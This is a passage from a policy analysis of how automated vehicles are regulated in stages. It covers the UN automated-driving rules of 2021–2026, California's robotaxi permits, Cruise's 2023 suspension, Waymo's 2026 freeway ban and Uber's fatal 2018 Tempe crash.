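The speed cap does not fit the dates as an explanation. BMW launched its system fourteen months after the legal limit had risen to 130 km/h, but never used the higher speeds this allowed. Mercedes waited two years to use some of the increase, and withdrew the system about a year later. Mercedes also sold Drive Pilot in California and Nevada, where the UN limit does not apply, with a top speed of 40 mph (64 km/h).

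The 60 km/h cap may still have limited these cars at the design stage. Companies settle a car's sensors, brakes and steering years before it goes on sale, and BMW and Mercedes designed these cars while 60 km/h was either the law or the expected law. Raising the legal limit does not increase the range of an existing car's sensors.

Cost and demand explain more. A Level 3 car needs backup steering and braking, and both makers added a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Buyers got little use out of the system. If an owner spends 15 minutes in suitable traffic on each of 220 working days a year, a €6,000 option comes to about €36 per hour of free time over three years. With only ten minutes of suitable traffic a week, it comes to about €230 an hour. Meanwhile, BMW was selling a supervised system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. Drivers had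 to keep watching the road, but they could use the system for most of a motorway journey.

Liability probably mattered less. A maker that tells drivers they may stop watching the road takes on more legal risk than one that tells them to keep watching, and companies surely took this into account. But that risk already existed when Mercedes launched in 2022, so it does not explain a withdrawal in 2026. The European Union's new product liability directive, which explicitly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, will cover supervised systems as well.

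The most likely explanation is therefore that the systems cost too much for what they did, and that the speed limit in force during their design was one reason they did so little. Separating the effect of the price from that of the speed limit would require data on how many buyers chose the option at 60 km/h and how many at 95 km/h.

For regulators, the result was close to what critics of staging predict. Few companies used the first-stage rule, and the two best-known products under it were no longer available by the time the forum voted on driverless vehicles. The stages also came out of order. The United Nations rule for supervised systems, which are less autonomous than Level 3 systems, took effect in September 2024, more than three years after the Level 3 rule.

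### The rules of June 2026

The forum adopted two instruments on 24 June 2026 because its members belong to two different treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States and China. Each country decides how far to write it into national law, so it can work with either self-certification or type approval. Draft UN Regulation No. 185 comes under the 1958 treaty and would let countries recognise each other's approvals. The two instruments have the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer by the vehicle security company Autocrypt.

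Both instruments cover systems that may ask a person to take over and systems that never do. They set no common speed limit and no list of permitted roads. Instead, the maker describes the operational design domain and has to show that the vehicle is safe within it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, sets out the main duties:

- The maker must run a safety management system, meaning a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the vehicle leaves service. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it.
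- The maker must write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.
- The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The maker also has to show that its simulations are credible.
- After release, the maker must monitor the vehicles, investigate safety problems, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its account of the hazards.

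For example, the maker of a driverless shuttle that runs at night might claim that the shuttle will stop for anyone who steps off the kerb. To support this claim, the maker could simulate thousands of such events, stage some of them with dummies on a track, and compare both sets of results with what happened on real streets. If the shuttles in service then had more near misses than the safety case predicted, the maker would have to find out why and correct both the safety case and the vehicle.

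Under this process, the vehicle must drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver", but it does not have to meet any numerical limit on its performance. The maker has to explain what the phrase means in practice. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats it as a general concept and a comparison that works for any technology.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an American industry body, supported adoption in its *Comments re* (2026) but complained that nobody can yet measure such a driver. It called the ban on causing collisions unachievable, since a sensor may be blocked or another driver may do something unforeseeable. It also objected that the simulation requirements cover even the qualifications of individual staff but don't specify how much testing is enough.

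Carmakers have an interest in fewer duties, but the last of these complaints is hard to dismiss. An official who rejects a weak safety case has no failed test to point to, and a company with good lawyers can use this to challenge the decision. But a fixed list of tests would be incomplete because, as London and Danks pointed out, nobody can list in advance every situation a driverless car will meet. Relying on the safety case makes the outcome depend heavily on the skill of the official who reads it.

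### What carried over from Regulation No. 157

| Matter | Regulation No. 157 | The 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Where the system may drive | Motorway-type roads, up to 60 and later 130 km/h | The conditions the maker declares and justifies |
| Vehicles | Cars, then also lorries and buses | Cars, lorries, buses and some light vehicles |
| Standard of driving | Avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions, with numerical limits for some cases | Match a competent and careful human driver, with no numerical limits |
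| If the person does not respond | The car stops, normally after at least ten seconds | The vehicle brings itself to a safe state; some systems never rely on a person |
| Proof | Physical tests, plus an audit of the maker's safety management | Safety case, three kinds of testing, audits |
| Recorder | Logs takeover requests, emergency stops and changes of control | Stores safety-related data for the authorities |
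| After sale | The maker reports critical incidents | Continuous monitoring and reporting, with defined categories of incident |

The recorder requirements are the clearest example of what the 2026 rules inherited from No. 157. The same group of experts wrote them for both. GlobalAutoRegs shows that as late as May 2026, the drafters were still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with the new term, "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", in a table of the 2026 text. They had probably adapted the table from earlier work.

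The new rules also kept the requirements for safety management and incident reporting, and expanded them from an annex into a central part of the regulation. This helps with the readiness test about data and powers, because an authority that has audited a company's safety procedures for a Level 3 car can audit them for a driverless one, even though the vehicles behave differently.

The handover rules fared worse, although No. 157 had covered them in most detail. GlobalAutoRegs lists several fixes to the new text that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed in September and October 2026. They asked for warnings that grow stronger when the person does not respond, and for the vehicle to shut off films and games when the handover starts. No. 157 had required both since 2021. They also pointed out that the new text does not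 clearly define when a handover starts, and asked that systems relying on a person stop the vehicle themselves if there is too little time to hand over.

Their proposals do not prove that the new rules would allow a dangerous handover. The maker's safety case must cover handovers, and Autocrypt reads the text as requiring the vehicle to reach a safe state if the person fails to respond. But the drafters replaced specific duties with general ones and are now considering whether to restore some of the specific ones. Britain found a related fault in the draft, which contains some requirements without instructions for assessing them and some assessment instructions that match no requirement.

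The connection is loose partly because the driverless rules were not developed from No. 157. The 2019 work plan had already set up two groups for automated driving in general, one to decide what such vehicles must do and the other to decide how to test them. Their work led to the 2026 text. Regulators therefore began work on driverless vehicles, the hardest stage, a year before they adopted No. 157, the easiest, and worked on both at once.

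This made the work harder to coordinate. In 2021 Japan's delegate warned that the timetable for raising the speed limit had to leave room for coordination with the two groups. The American delegate wanted those groups, rather than the No. 157 group, to handle lane changes made for convenience. But if the forum had waited for lessons from Level 3 cars before starting on driverless ones, it would have had only two products to learn from, both of which sold in small numbers and then disappeared from the market.

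Regulators are now applying some lessons from the rules for driverless vehicles to the older Regulation No. 157. GlobalAutoRegs reports that GRVA adopted changes to No. 157's safety management provisions in September 2026, three months after the forum adopted the driverless rules.

The people and institutions behind the earlier rules carried over to the new ones more than the clauses did. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Canada's delegate at the January 2026 meeting traced the new rules back ten years to two earlier groups. One of them, on automated steering, later drafted Regulation No. 157.

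Skill in assessing real vehicles is probably less widespread. At the same meeting, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to countries that only accept another country's approval. Britain's delegate answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. Germany's authority gained some experience from assessing Drive Pilot, but a country that accepts German approvals can apply No. 157 for years without examining a Level 3 car.

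### Unfinished parts and legal status

The forum has left several problems that matter mainly for driverless vehicles, including remote support, to a second phase. In an October 2026 paper, Britain distinguished between remote staff who switch a system off, watch over a fleet, give a vehicle information or drive it. The paper suggested that new rules might be needed for what a vehicle does when it expects help and none comes. A power cut could leave a city's robotaxis in that position, so a regulator would want such a rule in place beforehand.

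Japan raised a problem with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from reading the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's mistake or find its cause. This matters for the third readiness test, which is whether a regulator can find out what happened after a serious failure.

The European Commission is working on a way to learn from small fleets before anybody gets hurt. Using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, it tested whether warning signs such as a short following distance can distinguish crashes from normal driving. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, following distance identifies the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. If measures like these worked for driverless cars, a regulator could learn from a pilot that had no crashes. But the records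 come from human drivers, and driverless cars may become unsafe in ways that following distance does not reveal.

The second phase is due to produce its final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Stefano Ammirati, advocacy director of the international motoring federation FIA, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology" in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

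Draft Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new framework would take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure for No. 185 takes longer. The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026 and notified governments in a document dated 30 July. The regulation becomes law unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months (United Nations, 2026). Unless a dozen or so governments object by then, No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 in the countries that have not opted out.

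The global technical regulation doesn't require this wait, but it isn't directly binding. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and must give reasons if it finds that it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

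GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, argued in The Star's *UN* (2024) that the UN was settling the rules before the vehicles arrived, as it had done for electric cars. This fairly described countries where a maker needs type approval to sell a vehicle, because the missing rule kept most driverless cars off the market there. But the vehicles had already arrived in Phoenix, where Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in 2020, four months after the forum adopted its 60 km/h limit.

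## California's permit stages and the Cruise suspension

California was already licensing driverless taxis while the UN forum was working out how an automated car should behave in a motorway traffic jam. The state issues permits in stages, from testing with a trained driver on board to paid driverless rides. Waymo and General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, both went through these stages. On 10 August 2023 the state allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Eleven weeks later it ordered Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

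### The permits

Two state agencies issue the permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated vehicle may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousine companies, decides whether the company operating it may carry passengers. A company needs a DMV permit before it can apply for one from the CPUC.

| Permit | Agency | Rules date from | What it allows |
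|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | 2014 | Tests on public roads with a trained test driver in the driver's seat |
| Driverless testing | DMV | 2018 | Tests with nobody in the driver's seat |
| Deployment | DMV | 2018 | Use by the public |
| Pilot, with or without a driver | Commission | 2018 | Free rides for passengers |
| Deployment, with or without a driver | Commission | 2020 | Paid rides |

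To get the first permit, a company needs $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. Under the current text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the company must already have tested the car in controlled conditions that resemble each operational design domain (ODD) it plans to use. The test driver must watch the road, supervise the system and be able to take over immediately. The application costs only $3,600 and covers up to ten vehicles and twenty drivers.

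The 2018 rules replaced the test driver with other safeguards. To test without a driver, a company needed a communication link between the car and a remote operator. It also had to give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the car, and tell local governments where it would be testing, although they could not refuse the tests. For deployment, the company had to specify the car's operational design domain (ODD) and certify that the car could not drive itself outside that domain. The car also needed a recorder that kept sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the law did not require it to keep data from afterwards.

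The commission's early permits mainly required driving experience. The CPUC (2018) first proposed that a company drive its cars on California's roads for 90 days before carrying passengers, then cut this to 30 days in a revised draft. Driverless cars in the pilot could not carry strangers who split a fare. The CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) then created the permits for paid rides. An applicant for the driverless permit needed a passenger safety plan explaining how it would protect riders with no driver there to help them.

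Cruise took seven years to get from its first permit to its last. It began testing with drivers in 2015 and received a driverless testing permit in October 2020. The DMV's deployment permit followed in September 2021, but it allowed Cruise to operate only in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, and not in heavy rain or fog. According to the CPUC, Cruise received the commission's first driverless pilot permit in June 2021 and its first driverless deployment permit in June 2022.

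California therefore passes the readiness test on timing. When Cruise began charging for driverless rides, the state's deployment rules were four years old and its fare rules were about a year and a half old.

### How an operator widens its ODD

A company that wants to add a city, a type of road or operating hours applies to the DMV first. If it sells driverless rides, it then sends the commission an "advice letter" with an updated passenger safety plan. The commission's staff can approve this letter themselves, but the commissioners vote on a company's first application for a driverless deployment permit.

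The DMV approved the new areas for Waymo's latest expansion in 2025. Waymo applied to the CPUC on 28 January 2026 and added to its application in May. The CPUC (2026) approved it on 14 August, six and a half months after Waymo first applied. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that this single approval covered the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Waymo said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego.

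California divides testing into much finer stages than growth. Once a company has a deployment permit, one approval can open an area with millions of residents, and the company mostly decides how fast to add vehicles there.

### What the mileage minimums can prove

Since April 2026 the DMV has also required a company to complete at least 50,000 test miles for cars, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, before it moves to the next phase. An average American driver takes about four years to cover 50,000 miles.

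Suppose a company completes its miles without a single crash, which is the best result it could have. If the true crash rate is *r* per mile, the chance of no crash in *n* miles is

e^(−*rn*).

This falls below 5% once *r* exceeds about 3/*n*. At 95% confidence, 50,000 crash-free miles therefore rule out only rates above about 60 crashes per million miles, while 500,000 crash-free miles rule out rates above about 6.

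Human drivers do far better than either figure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND put the American rate at 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. A car that crashes thirty times as often could still complete a 50,000-mile test without a crash. The next table uses their figure, which covers all vehicles and is only a rough guide for trucks.

| True crash rate, compared with human drivers | Chance of no crash in 50,000 miles | Chance of no crash in 500,000 miles |
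|---|---|---|
| Half | 95% | 62% |
| The same | 91% | 39% |
| 5 times | 62% | 0.9% |
| 10 times | 39% | Under 0.01% |

If a regulator thought a car was equally likely to match human drivers or to crash five times as often, 50,000 miles without a crash would raise the chance that it matched them from 50% to only 59%. A 500,000-mile test distinguishes these two cases well, but requiring no crashes over that distance would fail most vehicles that drove as safely as people do.

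Deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. That distance is 5,500 times California's minimum for cars, and a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover it.

The calculation also assumes that the car drove itself without help. In the first testing phase, a test driver is there to prevent crashes, so a clean record partly reflects the driver's skill, which does not carry over to the next phase.

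The DMV cannot treat the minimums as proof of safety, but they are useful for finding common faults. If a car mishandles some ordinary situation once every 5,000 miles, a company should see about ten cases in 50,000 miles and is almost certain to see at least one. The minimums also stop a company from applying after a few weeks of demonstrations.

Most of the statistical evidence has to come from cars already serving the public. California's driverless cars covered more than two million miles in the three months to May 2024, according to the CPUC. At that pace, they would need about six months to cover the 3.9 million miles required to test the human injury rate in the same way, and 34 years to cover enough miles to test the death rate. This supports Gans's view that people learn about harm through use, at least for harms too rare to appear in a pilot.

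### Why the state dropped disengagement reports

For more than a decade, California's best-known safety statistic for automated vehicles was the number of disengagements, which are times when a test car's automation switches off or the test driver takes over. Companies reported their disengagements every year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

The DMV abolished these reports in 2026. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because companies had to include routine and precautionary interventions along with real failures. A test driver who takes over early because a cyclist looks unsteady adds to the count, but one who waits to see what happens may not, even though waiting is more dangerous. A company can also improve its figure by testing on easy streets.

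In the reports for 2022, Cruise averaged about 96,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo about 17,000. By that measure, Cruise was more than five times as ready as Waymo, yet the state suspended it less than a year later. The comparison doesn't show that Waymo was safer, because the two companies tested in different places and gave their drivers different instructions. Still, the main public measure from the first stage did not predict Cruise's problems in the next.

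Companies now report a test driver's takeover only when a malfunction or loss of performance kept the system from driving reliably. For driverless cars, the DMV has defined an "immobilization" as a stop in a traffic lane that requires a person to retrieve the car or drive it away. Immobilizations suit the driverless stage far better than takeovers do, since such stops had been San Francisco's main complaint.

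The old reports counted too much, but the narrower report on takeovers, which the industry had asked for, relies more on the company's judgement of its own system. If the sensors and software work as designed but the car makes a poor driving decision, the company may conclude that nothing malfunctioned.

### San Francisco asks for smaller steps

By early 2023 Cruise and Waymo wanted to offer paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night. In January the city's transport agencies asked the commission to approve a series of limited expansions instead, with each increase in hours, area or fleet size depending on how the cars had performed so far.

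They had reason to worry about growth. In a later challenge, published by its transport agency, the SFMTA, San Francisco argued that driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times by 7 August 2023. Some had driven over fire hoses or into active emergency scenes, and others had stopped and blocked public transport. The state did not require companies to track or report incidents with first responders, so much of this evidence came from the city.

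The commission assessed the applications against the rules it had written in 2020. The CPUC's draft *Resolution Approving Waymo LLC’s Application* acknowledged "continued and emerging challenges" but found that the company had met every requirement. The CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service* (2023) reached the same conclusion about Cruise. On 10 August the commissioners approved both by three votes to one.

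San Francisco objected that the commission had never asked whether the 2020 requirements were still sufficient. That criticism seems fair, even though the approval of Waymo survived the legal challenge. A year of paid driverless service had produced information about a problem the rules did not mention, but the commission did not use it to change the conditions for the next step. It adopted new reporting requirements in November 2024, fifteen months after the vote.

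On 11 August, the day after the vote, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked a street, which Cruise attributed to overloaded mobile networks near a music festival. On 17 August a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. After that collision, and within eight days of the vote, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, the kind of limit that the other state agency had declined to impose. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

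### The Cruise crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over. According to the DMV's suspension order, it moved about 20 feet and reached 7 mph while she was beneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

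The car pulled over because driverless cars are supposed to do so after many kinds of collision. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and did not recognise that a person was under the car. The manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a safer place, but it injured the person further.

Officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol met Cruise the next day. The suspension order states that the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned about it from another government agency, asked for the full recording and received it on 13 October.

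Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play it in full, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Even on this more favourable account, the regulator lacked the most important fact about the crash, because the staff knew that the car had dragged the woman and did not say so.

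On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide two days later and recalled 950 of them in November to change the software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and the service never resumed.

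### What the earlier permits had taught the regulator

The DMV had overseen Cruise for eight years by then, but none of its permits had tested what went wrong, which was the car's own behaviour after a serious collision. When a test driver is in the car, the driver decides what to do after a collision, so years of supervised testing could produce almost no evidence about what the car would do by itself.

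More test miles would not have helped much. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a 50,000-mile test would have had at most a 0.5% chance of revealing it.

Direct testing might have revealed much sooner that a Cruise car could drive off with a person under it. Engineers can put a dummy under a car on a test track and see whether the car moves, and they can simulate many versions of the same crash. California's permits did not require a company to show what its cars would do in this situation. Nobody can list every situation a taxi company should prepare for, but hitting a pedestrian is an obvious one.

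San Francisco's smaller steps would probably not have exposed this fault either, because it was too rare to be likely to appear in a small fleet. But they would have reduced the miles driven, and so the expected number of such crashes. Keeping the fleet to a quarter of its size would have cut that number by about three quarters. The smaller steps would also have given officials more time to deal with the stalled cars and blocked fire engines, which were common enough to appear even in a small fleet.

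The permits did help once the DMV had decided to act. It could stop Cruise's driverless cars at once without going to court, and it left the company's permit for testing with a driver in place, so Cruise could go back to an earlier stage. Waymo continued to operate. If California had used a single permit for all automated driving, suspending Cruise's would also have stopped its testing with a driver.

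On the third readiness test, California could stop the cars quickly but relied on the company to find out what had happened. That reliance caused most of the 22-day delay between the crash and the suspension. The failure occurred while the fleet was fairly small, as supporters of staging expect, although the commission had just cleared the way for a much larger one.

### The rules of April 2026

The DMV opened formal consultation on new rules in April 2025, held two further rounds on revised drafts and completed the rules a year later. Several of the rules address specific problems from 2023.

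Applicants at every phase must now describe their safety case, covering fourteen subjects. These include the company's procedures after a crash and the average and worst-case delays on the link between a car and its remote staff. The section on crashes covers how the company communicates, helps the people involved and collects data. It does not expressly require an explanation of how the car decides whether to move again, which was the fault in the Cruise case, although a competent safety case should cover this elsewhere.

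The DMV asks applicants to describe their evidence rather than submit all of it, because it expected the full evidence to be too technical and voluminous. It may bring in outside experts to review the application. As with the UN rules, much will depend on the reviewers' skill.

Police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously, an officer who saw one make an illegal turn had no driver to ticket. The notice goes to the manufacturer and carries no fine of its own, but it gives the DMV a record of violations that doesn't come from the company.

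Firefighters and police also gained two ways to deal with cars that get in their way:

- The company must answer a call from a first responder within 30 seconds.
- Emergency officials can declare an avoidance area around a fire, for example. The company then has two minutes to tell its cars to leave it or stay away.

These duties matter more as fleets grow. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out. A company might easily answer one call in 30 seconds but struggle when hundreds of cars need help at once, so the DMV will have to check how it performs under that load. A separate state law adds penalties of up to $10,000 from 2028 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The penalties will start about five years after the city's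 complaints reached the commission.

The DMV can also restrict part of an operation by limiting the size of a fleet, where it drives, how fast, or in what weather. In August 2023 the DMV had to ask Cruise to cut its fleet, but it can now order such a cut. For urgent cases, the rules define an "imminent hazard" as a condition with a substantial likelihood of causing severe injury before the DMV can finish investigating. The DMV also has formal procedures for demanding information about an incident.

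The rules also address a weakness of the SAE levels. A company could try to avoid the permits by describing its system as Level 2, which doesn't require them. The DMV may now use demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media coverage to decide whether a system is really Level 3 or above.

The main new stage covers heavy trucks. California had barred automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, but companies may now take them through the same phases as cars. A truck must keep to routes that are legal for its size and weight. It may use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses, because the DMV wanted to keep trucks off residential streets and out of school zones. Trucks carrying bulk liquids, oversize loads or hazardous materials that require warning placards are still barred.

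Companies persuaded the DMV to drop a requirement to submit every truck route in advance. The DMV will instead rely on safety cases, regular data reports and requests for information after incidents. It therefore starts regulating trucks with better tools than it had for cars in 2014, most of which came from experience with cars. This is the clearest support in California for the claim that early stages prepare a regulator for later ones, though the DMV applied these lessons to trucks after eight years of driverless permits and a serious injury.

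### Waymo's cars on the freeway

The DMV used its power to impose partial limits within seven months. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The company then accepted restrictions and recalled nearly 4,000 cars to fix the problem. In November three more cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

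On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the DMV considered the cars an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working. Waymo told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that nobody was hurt and no car crashed at the Highway 101 site. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not require (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

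This was a better response than the one to Cruise. The DMV acted within days, before anybody was injured, and removed only the part of the ODD where the fault was dangerous. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets. It could also keep testing on freeways with trained specialists on board, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

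But the restriction was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). After the first, Waymo resumed service with a fix that did not work well enough. The DMV has said the restriction will stay until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, which leaves open how much evidence would be enough.

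To show at 95% confidence that its cars stray into construction zones less than once per million freeway miles, Waymo would need three million freeway miles without an incursion. With specialists on board, it would also have to count every incursion they prevented. Closed-track tests can supply some of the evidence faster, because engineers can arrange cones, barriers and parked trucks in hundreds of ways. But the June recall presumably relied on such tests too.

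### The commission's 2026 decision

The commission was meanwhile revising its own passenger rules. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's draft dated 4 September, covered airports, changes to an operational design domain (ODD) and the return of suspended companies.

Los Angeles's transport department wanted companies to complete another 30 days of driving before carrying passengers in some new conditions, such as on freeways. San Francisco's county transport authority supported the same requirement for any change that significantly affected the passenger safety plan. Waymo replied that the 30 days were meant to give new companies experience on the road, which existing operators already had. Baker agreed with Waymo and proposed that no change of operational design domain (ODD) should require a new 30-day period. Under the proposal, companies would have to publish more about where,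 when and at what speeds their cars operate, and some would have one business day to report changes.

Two months later the DMV took Waymo off the freeways. The 30 days in the Los Angeles proposal would probably not have caught the problem, even though the DMV's action seems to support the proposal, since the first known incursions came about six months after Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. The weaker part of the draft is its reasoning, because experience on city streets is little evidence of how a car will treat a coned-off lane at 65 mph. London and Danks would have required new evidence for this kind of change. The DMV's approval of each ODD was a check of this sort, but it had not caught the fault.

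The draft also acknowledged a gap in the rules on suspension. The commission's permit lapses automatically when the DMV suspends or revokes its own. In 2018 the commission had decided that a pilot service could resume only after the commission itself found it safe. Its 2020 decision on paid rides kept the commission's permit suspended until the DMV reinstated its own, but did not specify what should happen then. If Cruise had fixed its cars and satisfied the DMV in 2024, it would have been unclear who had to approve its return to paid service or what Cruise had to prove.

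Under the draft, a company would first regain its DMV permit and then show the commission's staff that it had resolved the cause of the suspension. Staff could then reinstate the company or refer a difficult case to the commissioners. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wanted automatic reinstatement in the pilot when a suspension was unrelated to passenger safety. Airports wanted pilot services to resume with a safety driver, and San Francisco's transport agency wanted staff to be able to reinstate companies only in minor cases. Baker's solution is reasonable, but it came almost three years after the suspension that should have prompted it.

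In October, local officials and drivers were still pressing the commission to give local leaders control, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

The commissioners have since voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi services at airports, Hale reported in December (*California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, 2026). The draft would have made companies in the driverless programmes wait for written approval from the commission's staff. According to Hale, the commission dropped its own approval step, so a company with a permit mainly needs the airport's consent. The provisions on ODD changes and reinstatement may also have changed between the draft and the vote.

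The draft's reinstatement procedure applies when the DMV has suspended a permit. In November the DMV only restricted Waymo's permit, so the procedure would not cover the company's return to the freeway. The DMV therefore decides when Waymo's cars are safe enough to go back.

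## Uber, Tesla and systems that keep a human at the wheel

California requires permits for automated vehicles only at Level 3 and above. On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos fitted with its own self-driving equipment, with an Uber employee at the wheel. It did not apply for the state's permit for testing with a driver. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, argued that Uber did not need the permit because the cars could not drive without someone monitoring them, so they were no more autonomous than a Tesla on Autopilot.

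The DMV answered that the permit existed for cars like these. Twenty companies already held one, and all of them kept a person in the driver's seat. The permit cost only $150 at the time, but it required companies to report crashes and disengagements.

One of Uber's cars ran a red light on the day of the launch. Uber blamed the employee, but the New York Times later reported, based on internal documents, that the software had been driving. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. Arizona required no permit, and its governor had publicly invited the company. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017, but by then it was testing in Arizona too.

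### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published its findings in November 2019. It reconstructed the last few seconds:

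1. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.
2. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path.
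3. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was coming. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to keep the car from braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime.
4. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow. It hit her at 39 mph.

At about 44 mph, the car covers 110 metres in 5.6 seconds and can stop in about 28 metres if it brakes hard. If it had braked hard for only the last 1.2 seconds, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 17 mph, ignoring the brakes' response time. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

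Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier and rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at its operators. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as another contributing factor. It recommended that Arizona require developers to submit an application before testing, including a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have independent experts assess the applications.

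Uber had told California that its cars were not autonomous because a person was monitoring them. In Tempe, Vasquez was not monitoring the car, and Uber had no reliable way of knowing. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

A California permit would probably not have prevented the crash. It required a trained test driver but no second employee and no system for checking that the driver was watching, and nothing in the application would have exposed the classification fault. But it would have let the state act on poor supervision before somebody died. California later did this with the robotaxi developer Pony.ai. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state took away the company's permit for a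 second time over safety violations involving its test drivers.

### What "capable" means in California law

California's vehicle code defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a human operator's active control or monitoring. The definition excludes driver aids, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, that cannot do this.

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions on city streets. Tesla told the DMV in a letter that FSD was a Level 2 driver assistance feature. For about a decade, the company has held a permit for testing with a driver, but it has reported almost no test miles because it does not count driving with FSD as testing.

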